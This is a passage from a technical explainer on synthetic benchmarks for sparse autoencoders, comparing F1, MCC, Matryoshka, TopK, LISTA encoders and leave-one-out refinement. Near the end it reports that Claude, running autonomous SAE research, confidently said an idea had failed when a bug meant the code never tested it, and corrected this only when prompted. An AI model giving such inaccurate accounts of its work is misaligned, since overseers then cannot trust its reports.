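F1 and MCC can also move in opposite directions when the number of latents that fire changes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with average L0 values of 20 and 25. Increasing L0 from 20 to 25 lowered F1 from 0.818 to 0.732 but raised MCC slightly, from 0.753 to 0.757.

Allowing more latents to fire generally raises recall and lowers precision. The 4,096 most frequent features produce about 25 firings per sample. If an SAE with one latent for each of these features fires 45 latents per sample, at least 20 of those firings must be wrong. Its precision, pooled over all firings, therefore can't exceed 25/45, or 0.56, and its F1 can't exceed 0.71. If the SAE fires only 15 latents per sample, its recall can't exceed 15/25, or 0.60, which limits its pooled F1 to 0.75.

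On this reasoning, an L0 of 25 should be best, and yet BatchTopK does better at 20. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption. The silent latents leave the SAE with fewer correct firings, and BatchTopK fills the remaining places with false ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the SAE can produce only 19 correct firings per sample:

| L0 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
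| 20 | 19/20 = 0.95 | 19/25 = 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 19/25 = 0.76 | 19/25 = 0.76 | 0.76 |

The five extra firings are all false positives, so they lower precision without raising recall. The drop of 0.08 is close to the drop in the actual SAEs, although this calculation pools the firings, while the benchmark averages over latents.

Extra firings affect the decoder much less. Training on squared error sets a latent's direction mainly from the samples on which it fires strongly. In the earlier example of 1,000 true firings at 4.5 and 1,000 false ones at 0.05, the squared strength of the true firings is 8,100 times that of the false ones. The false firings lower F1 from 1 to 0.67 but barely change the direction. Chanin also concludes, from the curves for all five architectures, that MCC stays high despite over-firing as long as the latent still distinguishes its feature from noise.

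He measured both scores at seven L0 settings from 15 to 45. F1 fell steadily as L0 rose for standard L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matching Pursuit SAEs, and peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 for Matryoshka SAEs. MCC rose gently or levelled off. For most architectures, choosing L0 by F1 would therefore give a lower value than choosing it by MCC.

Changes in the data can also move the two scores in opposite directions. As the previous section showed, a wider spread of firing strengths lowered every SAE's F1, but it also raised every SAE's MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the wider spread makes a feature's direction easier to learn.

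Chanin treats F1 and MCC as valid measures of different aspects of quality. F1 matters more to someone who wants to use latents as detectors without adjusting them, while MCC matters more to someone who wants the directions themselves, for instance to add or remove a feature in a model's activations.

Small F1 differences can also come from differences in L0. BatchTopK's F1 fell by 0.087 as L0 rose by 5, or about 0.017 per unit. If the decline is even over that range, an SAE that fires 0.6 fewer latents per sample would gain 0.01 in F1 without having learned better features. Such a mismatch can easily arise because BatchTopK's fixed threshold and the tuning of L1 and JumpReLU SAEs only approximate the target L0. Comparing F1 scores to the nearest hundredth therefore requires each SAE's L0 during the evaluation, not just the setting used in training.

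## How well do current methods recover known features?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures on SynthSAEBench-16k: standard L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and trained five SAEs per setting with different training seeds. They used the recommended 4,096 latents and 200 million samples. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, a controller adjusted the sparsity coefficient during training until L0 reached its target.

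No SAE came close to perfect recovery. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but their reconstruction was poor. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but poor F1 and MCC. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs fell in between, with nearly identical F1 scores at an L0 of 20 and of 25. For most architectures, the spread between seeds was too small to see on the plots.

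Chanin later trained the same five architectures at seven L0 settings, and their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A decoder trained on the true firings reached 0.87.

### Why Matryoshka SAEs lead

The likely reason is absorption. If one latent can represent "dog and poodle" together, the SAE needs only one active latent for a poodle instead of two. Training for sparsity therefore favors a dog latent that doesn't fire on poodles. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first 128 latents also have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, so if the poodle latent isn't among them, the dog latent has to fire on poodles too.

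The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a test of the Matryoshka design by Bussmann and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. The design cut a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, but explained variance, which measures reconstruction accuracy, fell by two percentage points.

The benchmark's data suit the Matryoshka design unusually well. Its trees have 128 roots, 512 children and 2,048 grandchildren, and parents fire more often than their children. The Matryoshka SAEs used nested groups of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, so the smallest group had one latent for each root. The larger groups match the tree levels less closely because each includes the smaller ones. The match may be a coincidence, but nobody could arrange it for a language model, where the number of top-level concepts is unknown.

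Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried deeper trees, with two children per parent and six levels below the root. Matryoshka SAEs still performed best, but those trees also had 128 roots. According to the same survey, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs on networks trained to play board games, where researchers know the true state of the board. Their advantage probably depends on how hierarchical the features are.

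Tuning also helped. Matryoshka SAEs had many nearly dead latents at low L0, which lowered their scores. The usual remedy trains dead latents to reconstruct what the full SAE misses. This is a poor target for latents in the first group of 128, because that group alone leaves a much larger error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each group its own auxiliary loss, which improved the scores and reduced the number of dead latents without eliminating them. They also adjusted JumpReLU's starting values for the synthetic data. The results compare versions they had tuned, and more tuning of the other designs might narrow the gaps.

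### Precision, recall and the choice of L0

Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision because the SAEs let through weaker candidates, a growing share of which were interference. Earlier studies found the same trade-off in SAEs trained on language models.

Matryoshka's lead depends on the L0 used for the comparison, because its F1 peaks at a higher L0 than the other designs' F1 does. BatchTopK's F1 at an L0 of 20 is 0.06 below Matryoshka's peak, and at an L0 of 25 it is 0.15 below.

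This affects the benchmark's follow-up experiments, nearly all of which used an L0 of 25. The ranking is probably right, because Matryoshka also led when every design could use its best L0, but the follow-up F1 gaps likely overstate the difference.

### The supervised probe

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained supervised probes to find out how much better a detector could do. They sampled 2 million activations, using 80% for training and the rest for testing. For each of the 4,096 most frequent features, they fitted a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the activation's 768 numbers and predicts whether the feature is firing. They then used 200,000 of the training samples to choose a separate cutoff for each feature.

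| Measure | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| Recall | 0.968 | 0.971 |
| F1 | 0.974 | 0.978 |

These probes make about 52 errors per 1,000 firings, compared with 240 for the best SAE. They are also far better than the simple detector described earlier, which projects the activation onto a feature's own direction and had an F1 of about 0.5 on the rarest features. Part of the difference is that the probes cover features that fire more often. But a trained probe can also learn weights that avoid the directions of the most common features, which cause much of the interference. It can also use the direction of a feature's parent as evidence, since a child feature never fires without its parent.

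Like a probe, a latent in an L1, JumpReLU or BatchTopK SAE takes a weighted sum of the activation and fires if the result exceeds a cutoff. Copying the probes' weights into an SAE's encoder and using the true directions as its decoder would give an F1 of about 0.974, so these encoders could detect features much better than they learn to. The shortfall comes from the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction but does not measure whether a latent fires at the right times.

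The probes' score is a useful reference point, but it isn't a strict upper bound. Each probe works independently, so a method that first worked out which other features were firing and subtracted them would face less interference. The probes' training also didn't maximise F1 directly; only the choice of cutoff did. Finally, the two averages cover different features. The probes' average covers the 4,096 most frequent features, while an SAE's covers whichever features its latents match, and two latents can match the same one. An SAE that concentrated on easy features could therefore score higher than the probes without being a better detector. The score of 0.989 from the opening section is already higher than the probes' 0.974.

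### What happens when the space gets more crowded

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso next varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the 16,384 features. The formula from the section on building the benchmark gives a typical similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour of about 0.28 in 256 dimensions and 0.11 in 1,536. They trained every SAE at an L0 of 25 and used more samples for the larger SAEs.

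More overlap lowered the explained variance of every architecture except Matching Pursuit. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better, as measured by explained variance, but recovered the features less accurately, as measured by F1 and MCC.

The selection procedure suggests why. Each step takes the residual $r$, the part of the activation still unexplained, and subtracts its projection onto the closest decoder direction $w$. This always shrinks the residual, whether or not the corresponding feature is present:

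$$\|r_{\text{new}}\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - (w \cdot r)^2$$

If the decoder consisted of 4,096 random directions, the best of them would have a cosine similarity of about $3.6/\sqrt{D}$ with any given residual, because the largest of 4,096 standard normal draws is typically about 3.6. Subtracting the residual's projection onto that direction would remove a fraction $13/D$ of its squared length in a single step, which is 1.7% in 768 dimensions and 5% in 256. An SAE therefore gains more from chance matches when the space is more crowded.

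The other architectures are less able to do this because their encoders score every latent from the original activation, rather than from what remains after subtracting the first few latents' contributions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may explain why simple encoders are so hard to beat.

The result is convincing for the tested version, which took a fixed number of steps on every sample. When few features fire, the later steps have little left to fit except interference and features that have no latent. A rule for stopping early might help, but the experiment did not include one because it complicates training and nobody had shown that it improves results. The experiment also does not show whether extra selection steps would help an SAE that has already learned good directions.

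### Other changes to the data

Most other changes left the ranking intact. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance for every design except Matryoshka, which had trouble with dead latents, and slightly lowered F1. This fits earlier findings that SAEs merge correlated features to improve reconstruction. Changing the number of shared random variables behind the correlations made almost no difference, and scaling all the firing probabilities or deepening the trees did not change the overall pattern. The exception was the spread of firing strengths. When it was very wide, the standard L1 SAE, which usually ranks near the bottom, had the highest MCC, a result that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain.

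### A much bleaker result

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues reached a far more pessimistic conclusion in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where they packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. The features fire independently, about 20 per sample. All features are equally common in one version of the data, while in the other their firing probabilities range from about 6% down to 3 in a million. To favor the SAEs, the researchers gave them 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data.

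They scored recovery by finding, for each true feature, the latent whose decoder direction is most similar:

$$\text{Recovery}(d_i) = \max_j \frac{d_i \cdot w_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. When feature frequencies varied, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

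The firing probabilities make the second result less surprising. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the rarest half account for less than 1%, so an SAE can miss thousands of rare features and lose very little explained variance. About half of the features also fire less often than the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench-16k.

But uneven frequencies can't account for the failure on equally common features, where three architectures explained two-thirds of the variance even though almost all of their directions were wrong.

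### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The datasets differ in several ways at once:

| | SynthSAEBench-16k | The 3,200-feature data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Features firing per sample | 34 | 20 |
| Similarity to closest neighbour | 0.15 | About 0.4 |
| Firing strength relative to interference | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Latents per feature | 0.25 | 1 |
| Dependence between features | Trees and correlations | None |
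| What the main score averages or counts | Latents | Features |

The value of 0.4 comes from the same approximation as before:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 3200}{100}} \approx 0.40$$

Overlap is probably the most important difference. If $k$ features fire with similar strengths in $D$ dimensions, a firing is about $\sqrt{D/k}$ times as strong as the typical interference, which gives the 4.8 and 2.2 in the table. For a feature that fires on one sample in 160, as in the equally common data, a simple detector with the best possible cutoff has an F1 of about 0.93 at SynthSAEBench-16k's level of interference and 0.34 at the other level, assuming interference follows a bell curve.

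Even a search that already knows all the true directions, and looks for the sparsest combination that produces a given activation, can fail if there are too few dimensions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the number of dimensions needed to guarantee success grows in proportion to $k \ln(N/k)$. This expression is about 210 for SynthSAEBench-16k, which has 768 dimensions, and about 102 for the 3,200-feature data, which have 100. The formula leaves out a constant factor, usually above 1, so the smaller dataset probably has too few dimensions for such a search to work reliably. TopK still learned nearly all the directions there when the features were equally common, but its latents may not have fired at the right times, which the recovery score doesn't measure.

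Korznikov and colleagues got worse results than those on the benchmark even though they used one latent per feature, while the benchmark has only one for every four features. A shortage of latents therefore can't explain their worse results.

An F1 of 0.88 and a recovery rate of 7 to 9% of features can't be compared directly because they measure different things, and the scoring rules make the contrast look larger. The oracle from the previous section, with 4,096 perfect latents, scores 1 on F1 and MCC, but it would score 25% if the measure were the share of the 16,384 features with a close match. With a cutoff of 0.8, a latent with a similarity of 0.79 also counts as a complete failure, though it adds 0.79 to the sum behind MCC.

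### The same data, a different ranking

Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four architectures on SynthSAEBench itself, which removes the difference in data. They report explained variance and the mean maximum cosine similarity between true and learned features:

| Architecture | Target L0 | Explained variance | Mean maximum similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
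| TopK | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.773 | 0.309 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK also ranks first on SynthSAEBench. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* attributes TopK's success on the paper's own synthetic data to a simplified setup, because TopK had no such advantage on a language model. But SynthSAEBench includes feature trees and correlations, so the simplicity of the paper's data can't be the whole explanation.

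Matryoshka's last place is harder to reconcile with the benchmark authors' results, in which it had the highest MCC. BatchTopK's score at an L0 of 20 is also only 0.32, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report an MCC of 0.753 for the same architecture and L0. A different way of averaging could produce a gap like this, since a mean over all 16,384 features includes the 12,288 that a narrow SAE has no latent for. But it can't account for TopK's scores. With 4,096 perfect latents, the features without one would still have a closest latent with a similarity of about 0.13 by chance, and the mean over all features would be

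$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 1 + 12{,}288 \times 0.13}{16{,}384} \approx 0.35$$

TopK scored 0.64 and 0.83. Either the SAEs had many more than 4,096 latents, or the average was taken over latents. If it was taken over latents, BatchTopK's low score must come from worse training, because matching each latent to its closest feature can't give a lower average than MCC's one-to-one matching. Korznikov and colleagues say they reused the hyperparameters from their own synthetic experiment, whereas the benchmark's makers had tuned several designs to it.

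The gap between TopK and BatchTopK also suggests a training problem. The two designs differ mainly in whether they fix the number of firings per sample or per batch, yet TopK scores twice as high at an L0 of 20. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit makes training less likely to settle on wrong directions. A fair test would train plain TopK with 4,096 latents under the benchmark's recommended settings and score it with F1 and MCC. Until then, Matryoshka's lead holds only among the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, which didn't include plain TopK.

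## How do leave-one-out refinement and new training schemes raise the score?

The supervised probes showed that an SAE's encoder could reach an F1 of about 0.97 if training found the right weights. In early 2026, Chanin had an AI agent look for a design that would reach that score. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, which could write and run programs on a server. *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes the experiment.

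Chanin put the instructions in a text file, and a loop repeatedly prompted Claude to follow them. On each pass, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained SAEs and wrote a report. Training one SAE took about 20 minutes, so Claude could make many attempts in a single night. Chanin steered the work mainly by editing a list of ideas in the file.

By morning F1 had risen from 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day it reached 0.97, which means a quarter as many errors as at the start. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84, closing two-thirds of the gap to the 0.87 achieved by a decoder trained on the true firings.

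The final design is a Matryoshka SAE with five changes:

| Change | Source of the idea | Reported effect on the scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower K during training | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried | Helps, no figure |
| Detach the inner Matryoshka levels | An option in Chanin's code, which he also suggested | Helps, no figure |
| One-step LISTA encoder | Claude, from a 2010 paper | A few percentage points |
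| TERM loss | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts | Very minor |
| Sort latents by firing frequency | Chanin | Helps, no figure |

### Changes to the training

Claude started training with a higher K, the average number of latents BatchTopK selects per sample, and lowered it steadily to the target. This probably helps because a latent that isn't selected on a sample learns nothing from that sample's reconstruction error. Starting with a high K lets more latents learn a feature before selection becomes stricter. Anthropic had already recommended something similar for JumpReLU SAEs, and a commenter pointed out that the Llama Scope project had also lowered K in this way.

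The second change affects how the Matryoshka SAE's first 128 latents are trained. These latents belong to all four of the SAE's nested groups, so all four reconstruction errors normally influence them. Claude blocked the influence of the two middle groups, leaving the error of the full reconstruction and, presumably, that of the first group. Chanin doesn't explain why this works. The middle groups may encourage absorption. When a dog latent shares a reconstruction with a few hundred more specific latents, training may put more pressure on it not to activate on poodles.

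Sorting by frequency changes which latents belong to each group. Normally a latent's position in the list is fixed, so if latent 3,000 learns a very common feature, the SAE has to unlearn it there and learn it again near the front. Chanin instead ranks the latents by how often they fire and forms the groups from that ranking, so latent 3,000 moves into the first group. Dead latents drop to the end, where they only need to help with the full reconstruction. He thinks ranking by average squared strength would be more rigorous, since a feature's contribution to the error depends on its strength as well as its frequency.

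TERM, short for tilted empirical risk minimisation, replaces the average loss over a batch of $n$ samples with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TERM}} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{t\,\ell_i}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on sample $i$, and $t$ controls how much extra weight the badly reconstructed samples get. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average. Claude used a $t$ of about 0.002. At that value, a sample with a loss of 150 has $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, times as much influence on training as a sample with a loss of 50. Claude took the loss from *Decoding Dark Matter*, a paper on SAEs for rare concepts that doesn't propose the loss as a general improvement.

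### The one-step LISTA encoder

The LISTA encoder is the only one of the five changes that alters how a trained SAE computes its latents. It is based on ISTA, a classical algorithm that guesses the active features, reconstructs the input, uses the error to correct the guess, and repeats. LISTA, which Gregor and LeCun published in 2010, speeds this up by learning the matrices used in each step. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), 10 to 20 learned steps can match the results that a faster variant of ISTA needs more than 100 steps to reach.

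Claude used a single correction. The SAE first encodes the activation as usual:

$$h = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f = \text{BatchTopK}(h)$$

It then computes the reconstruction error $r$, passes it through the same encoder matrix, adds 0.3 times the result, and selects again:

$$r = x - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}} f, \qquad f_{\text{new}} = \text{BatchTopK}(h + 0.3\,W_{\text{enc}}\, r)$$

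For example, suppose an activation contains the dog feature at strength 4.5 and the cat feature at strength 1.2. The SAE also has a wolf latent, whose direction has a similarity of 0.3 to dog and 0 to cat. Dog and cat are perpendicular, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and the SAE may keep two latents:

| Latent | First value | Selected at first | Corrected value | Selected at the end |
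| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 4.50 | Yes | 4.38 | Yes |
| Wolf | 1.35 | Yes | 0.95 | No |
| Cat | 1.20 | No | 1.56 | Yes |

The wolf latent's initial value comes entirely from its overlap with dog. Once the dog latent has accounted for that part of the activation, the wolf latent's contribution is all error, and the correction reduces it. The same correction raises the cat latent, because the missing cat feature is also part of the error.

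More elaborate versions raised explained variance, but their latents tracked the true features less well. These versions ran more than three iterations, learned the weight instead of fixing it at 0.3, or learned a separate encoder matrix for each step. Chanin concludes that the SAE was overfitting, which would match what happened with Matching Pursuit.

The result for extra iterations may have another cause. In the code Chanin printed, each iteration subtracts the latest reconstruction from what the previous iteration left over, whereas ISTA subtracts it from the original activation. The two are the same on the first iteration. By the second, the printed code has subtracted a nearly complete reconstruction twice, so the remainder is roughly the negative of the activation, and the correction lowers almost every active latent. Training can partly adapt to this, and the higher explained variance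 does suggest overfitting. But if the experiments used this loop, they don't show that a second proper ISTA step would hurt.

### How much each change contributed

Chanin published no ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to see how far the score falls, so the only indications of how much individual changes helped are his remarks in the table above. If LISTA added a few percentage points and TERM very little, the other three changes together account for much of the 0.09 gain in F1, but it is unknown which of them matters most or whether some have no effect.

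An ablation would take only about 10 hours on one GPU. It would train the final design and five versions that each lack one change, with five seeds for each of the six designs, and each SAE takes 20 minutes to train.

It would also help because Claude's own conclusions weren't always reliable. In one case a bug kept the code from testing an idea, and Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It corrected the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. Claude also tended to build on the first things that worked instead of trying very different ideas, so although the five changes work well together on this benchmark, other combinations might do as well. Chanin also suspects that some of the gain is specific to the one synthetic model.

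### The leave-one-out rule

Bart Bussmann, first author of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka papers, wrote in a comment under the post that he had run the same kind of search two weeks earlier. His Claude agents found a different solution with an F1 of 0.989. Its main new part is leave-one-out refinement, which switches off doubtful latents in a trained SAE.

The SAE first encodes and reconstructs the activation as usual, leaving an error $r = x - \hat{x}$. Now take one active latent with value $f$ and decoder direction $d$. Without it, the reconstruction would lack $f d$, so the error would be $r + f d$. The rule measures how far this new error points along $d$:

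$$s = (r + f d)\cdot d = r \cdot d + f\,\|d\|^2$$

The rule keeps the latent's value if $s$ is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. One matrix multiplication gives the scores for all the latents, so the method needs no loop. In Bussmann's experiment, it removed about a third of the active latents.

When $d$ has length 1, $s$ is also the strength that would minimise the reconstruction error if every other latent kept its value. A real firing should therefore have a score near the feature's true strength, and a false one should have a score near zero. In the example with dog and cat, the wolf latent's value after the first encoding is 1.35, and the error points against it by the same amount:

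$$s = -1.35 + 1.35 = 0$$

The rule would remove wolf but couldn't switch on cat, because it only considers latents that are already active. The LISTA encoder can do both, which is the main difference between the two methods. They are otherwise closely related. If the encoder and decoder use the same unit-length directions, and we ignore the encoder's offset, $s$ is the value that the LISTA formula would give an active latent with a weight of 1 instead of 0.3.

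Bussmann describes the idea as checking whether removing a latent would hurt the reconstruction. The score doesn't quite measure that. Removing the latent changes the squared error by

$$\|r + f d\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = f\,\big(2\,r\cdot d + f\,\|d\|^2\big)$$

Removal hurts the reconstruction only when this is positive, or equivalently when $s$ is more than half of $f\,\|d\|^2$. The rule compares $s$ with the same threshold whatever the value of $f$, so the two tests can disagree in both directions. Take a direction of length 1 and a threshold of 0.3:

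| $f$ | $r \cdot d$ | Score $s$ | Leave-one-out rule | Change in squared error if removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Keep | −2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Remove | +0.06 |

In the first row, the latent fires at four times the best strength. Removing it would lower the error by 2, but the rule keeps it because a small part of its contribution is useful. In the second row, the latent slightly improves the reconstruction, but the rule removes it for being too weak.

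A fixed threshold is a sensible way to detect features on this benchmark. Features usually fire at a strength of 4 or 5, so a latent whose best strength is 0.25 is almost certainly responding to interference, even if it helps the reconstruction. By the same reasoning, the latent in the first row is probably false too, and a threshold of 0.3 would be too low to exclude it. Bussmann doesn't say in his comment which threshold he used or how he chose it. Using the true features to choose it would be easy on synthetic data but impossible on a language model.

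Leave-one-out refinement leaves out one latent on one sample, without any retraining. It is unrelated to leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the model to all data samples but one, tests it on the missing sample, and repeats this for every sample to estimate how well the model will do on new data. An F1 of 0.989 "with leave-one-out" is therefore not a cross-validated score.

### What pruning does to precision and recall

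Switching latents off can remove false firings, which raises precision. It can't add a firing that the SAE missed, so recall can only stay the same or fall. If pruning removed every false firing and no real ones, precision would be 1 and F1 would be

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1 + R}$$

where $R$ is the recall before pruning. To reach 0.989, the SAE needed an average recall of at least 0.978 before the rule was applied. An SAE with a precision and recall of 0.97 couldn't get there, because even perfect pruning would only raise it to 0.985.

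Bussmann's comment doesn't identify the SAE he started from, its F1 before pruning or the number of training seeds. For details it links to a report that Claude wrote. But the share of latents removed allows a rough estimate. Suppose precision and recall are both 0.989 after pruning. For every 1,000 real firings, the pruned SAE fires 1,000 times and is right 989 times. If the rule removed a third of the firings, the SAE fired about 1,500 times before, and at most 1,000 of those firings were right:

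| | Firings | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before pruning | 1,500 | 989 to 1,000 | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.989 to 1 | 0.79 to 0.80 |
| After pruning | 1,000 | 989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

This estimate pools all firings, while the benchmark averages over latents, so the real starting score may differ. Still, it suggests that without the rule, the SAE fired far too often and would have scored below an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. The rule would then have raised the score by about 0.19, much more than the 0.02 gap between Bussmann's score and Chanin's. Adding it to Chanin's final SAE might help far less, since that SAE has few false firings left to remove.

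The estimate also explains why the approach works so well. Raising L0 increases recall but lowers precision, and pruning lets one train an SAE at a high L0 and remove the false firings afterwards. The higher L0 may also improve the decoder, because MCC rose gently with L0 for most architectures. Pruning doesn't change the decoder, so it can't affect MCC or uniqueness. Bussmann gave no MCC for his SAE.

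Pruning can cost recall when other latents have already accounted for a feature. One case is absorption. Suppose the dog and poodle features both fire at 4.5 and are perpendicular, and the poodle latent has absorbed dog, so its direction lies halfway between the two features. At a strength of 6.4, this latent reconstructs the whole activation. If the dog latent also fires, correctly, at 4.5, it adds something that the reconstruction already contains. Its score is

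$$s = -4.5 + 4.5 = 0$$

The rule removes it and keeps the poodle latent, whose score is 3.2, so a correct firing becomes a missed one. An F1 of 0.989 would be very hard to reach if this happened often, so Bussmann's SAE probably had little absorption. On an SAE with a lot of absorption, the rule could make recall clearly worse.

Duplicate latents can also cause the rule to lose a feature. If two latents share a feature's direction and both fire at its full strength of 4.5, the reconstruction contains the feature twice. Each latent scores zero because the other is enough to reconstruct the feature. The rule evaluates both against the same reconstruction, so it removes both. A slower version that removed one latent at a time and recomputed the error would keep the second.

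### Why the score can pass the linear probes

The two averages may cover different features, which could explain some of the gap between 0.989 and the supervised probes' 0.974. But there is also good reason to expect a method like this to beat any linear probe.

Even a well-trained probe picks up some interference, because it computes a single weighted sum and there are far more features than dimensions. Leave-one-out refinement first estimates which other features are present and subtracts them. This leaves the feature in question plus interference from whatever the SAE didn't reconstruct.

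The benefit can be large. The 34 features that fire on an average sample cause interference of just under 1. If an SAE perfectly represented and subtracted the 25 or so that are among the 4,096 most frequent, only about nine would still interfere:

$$\sqrt{9} \times 4.2 \times 0.036 \approx 0.45$$

For a feature that fires on one sample in 2,000, the simple detector with a cutoff of 2 raised 35 false alarms for each real firing. With the interference reduced to 0.45, the same cutoff would raise about one false alarm for every 100 real firings. This is a best case, because real decoder directions are inaccurate, so subtracting them leaves errors, and because the trained probes were already much better than the simple detector.

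Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) proved a more general version of this point in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. They considered features that are either on or off, fire independently, and produce an activation with some random noise. If a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to at least one other feature's, no function of a single weighted sum can give the exact probability that the feature is on. This is because the evidence for one feature depends on which others are present.

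Wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler, illustrates what statisticians call explaining away. A wet roof makes rain more likely, and since rain would also explain the grass, the sprinkler becomes less likely. The proof covers standard L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with fixed thresholds. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, because whether one latent fires depends on the values of all the others. It also doesn't cover the LISTA encoder or leave-one-out refinement, because both use a reconstruction built from many latents.

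The leave-one-out score even appears in the mathematics of their model. Vafaii and colleagues find the probability $q_i$ that each feature is on by updating all the probabilities repeatedly. If one takes their equations with noise of variance 1 and the standard weighting, the probabilities stop changing when

$$\log\frac{q_i}{1 - q_i} = \log\frac{\pi_i}{1 - \pi_i} + d_i \cdot \Big(x - \sum_{j \neq i} q_j d_j\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d_i\|^2$$

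Here $\pi_i$ is how often the feature fires overall. The middle term on the right is the leave-one-out score, with probabilities in place of the latents' values. So Bussmann's agents found one step of a well-founded method for deciding which features are present. A rare feature has a small $\pi_i$, so it needs a higher score before it is more likely to be on than off. A separate threshold for each latent should therefore work better than a single one.

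The proof is limited evidence for the 0.989. It concerns exact probabilities, while F1 depends only on whether a latent fires, and a single weighted sum might still get that right nearly every time. The benchmark's features also vary in strength and depend on one another. The proof shows that a method can do better than a linear probe, but not by how much.

Experiments support the general idea more than this particular rule. Vafaii and colleagues built an SAE called BeFOND, which replaces the encoder with repeated explaining away, and tested it on SynthSAEBench with three training seeds. It had the highest MCC at every level of feature overlap tested. Removing the interactions between latents reduced recovery, especially when features overlapped more. Letting active latents suppress one another reversed much of that drop. But BeFOND also learns its decoder in a new way, and the listed baselines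 don't include leave-one-out refinement.

But better inference doesn't always help. According to Vafaii and colleagues, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* replaced an SAE's encoder with an iterative method but kept the learned decoder, and this didn't close the gap in feature recovery. The paper concluded that the learned directions were the bottleneck. Leave-one-out refinement also relies on a finished decoder, so it should work only when the directions are already fairly good.

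Matching Pursuit also works from the remaining error, but it does badly on F1. It uses the error to add latents, some of which match only by chance, whereas leave-one-out refinement can only remove latents.

### Using the rule during training

Chanin asked in reply whether the rule could also work during training. Bussmann thought it could, but worried about latents that fire strongly without helping, because nothing would push them to fire less.

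Training adjusts a latent's value by following the slope of the loss. In an ordinary SAE, the slope of the squared error with respect to that value is $-2\,r\cdot d$. For the latent in the earlier example with $r \cdot d = -1.5$, the slope is 3, so training lowers its value. If the rule removes a false latent before the SAE computes its loss, the loss no longer depends on the latent's value. The slope is then zero, so training doesn't push the encoder to stop producing the false firing. The decision to keep or remove a latent can't train the encoder either, because it changes in a jump and has no slope to follow.

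Even a false firing that the rule always removes can affect the other latents' scores, because the rule computes them from the first reconstruction, which includes the false firing. In the earlier example, the false wolf latent lowers the dog latent's score from 4.5 to about 4.1. If false latents could grow without limit, they could push the scores of real ones below the threshold.

Bussmann suggests using the rule as an auxiliary loss instead. He didn't specify a formula, but one version would train the SAE on its ordinary reconstruction and add a penalty on the value of every latent that fails the test. The penalty would push false firings toward zero, and the encoder would learn to avoid some of them. It couldn't avoid them all because, by the theorem of Vafaii and colleagues, an encoder that computes each latent from one weighted sum can't fully account for the other features. Some of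 the benefit would therefore still require the second pass.

Claude's SAE improved when it was trained with the LISTA encoder's correction in place, which is some evidence that training through a correction can work. But LISTA's correction changes the latents' values gradually, so it doesn't pose quite the same problem. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of leave-one-out refinement in training or an independent replication of the 0.989 score.

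## How much do scores change when only the random seed changes?

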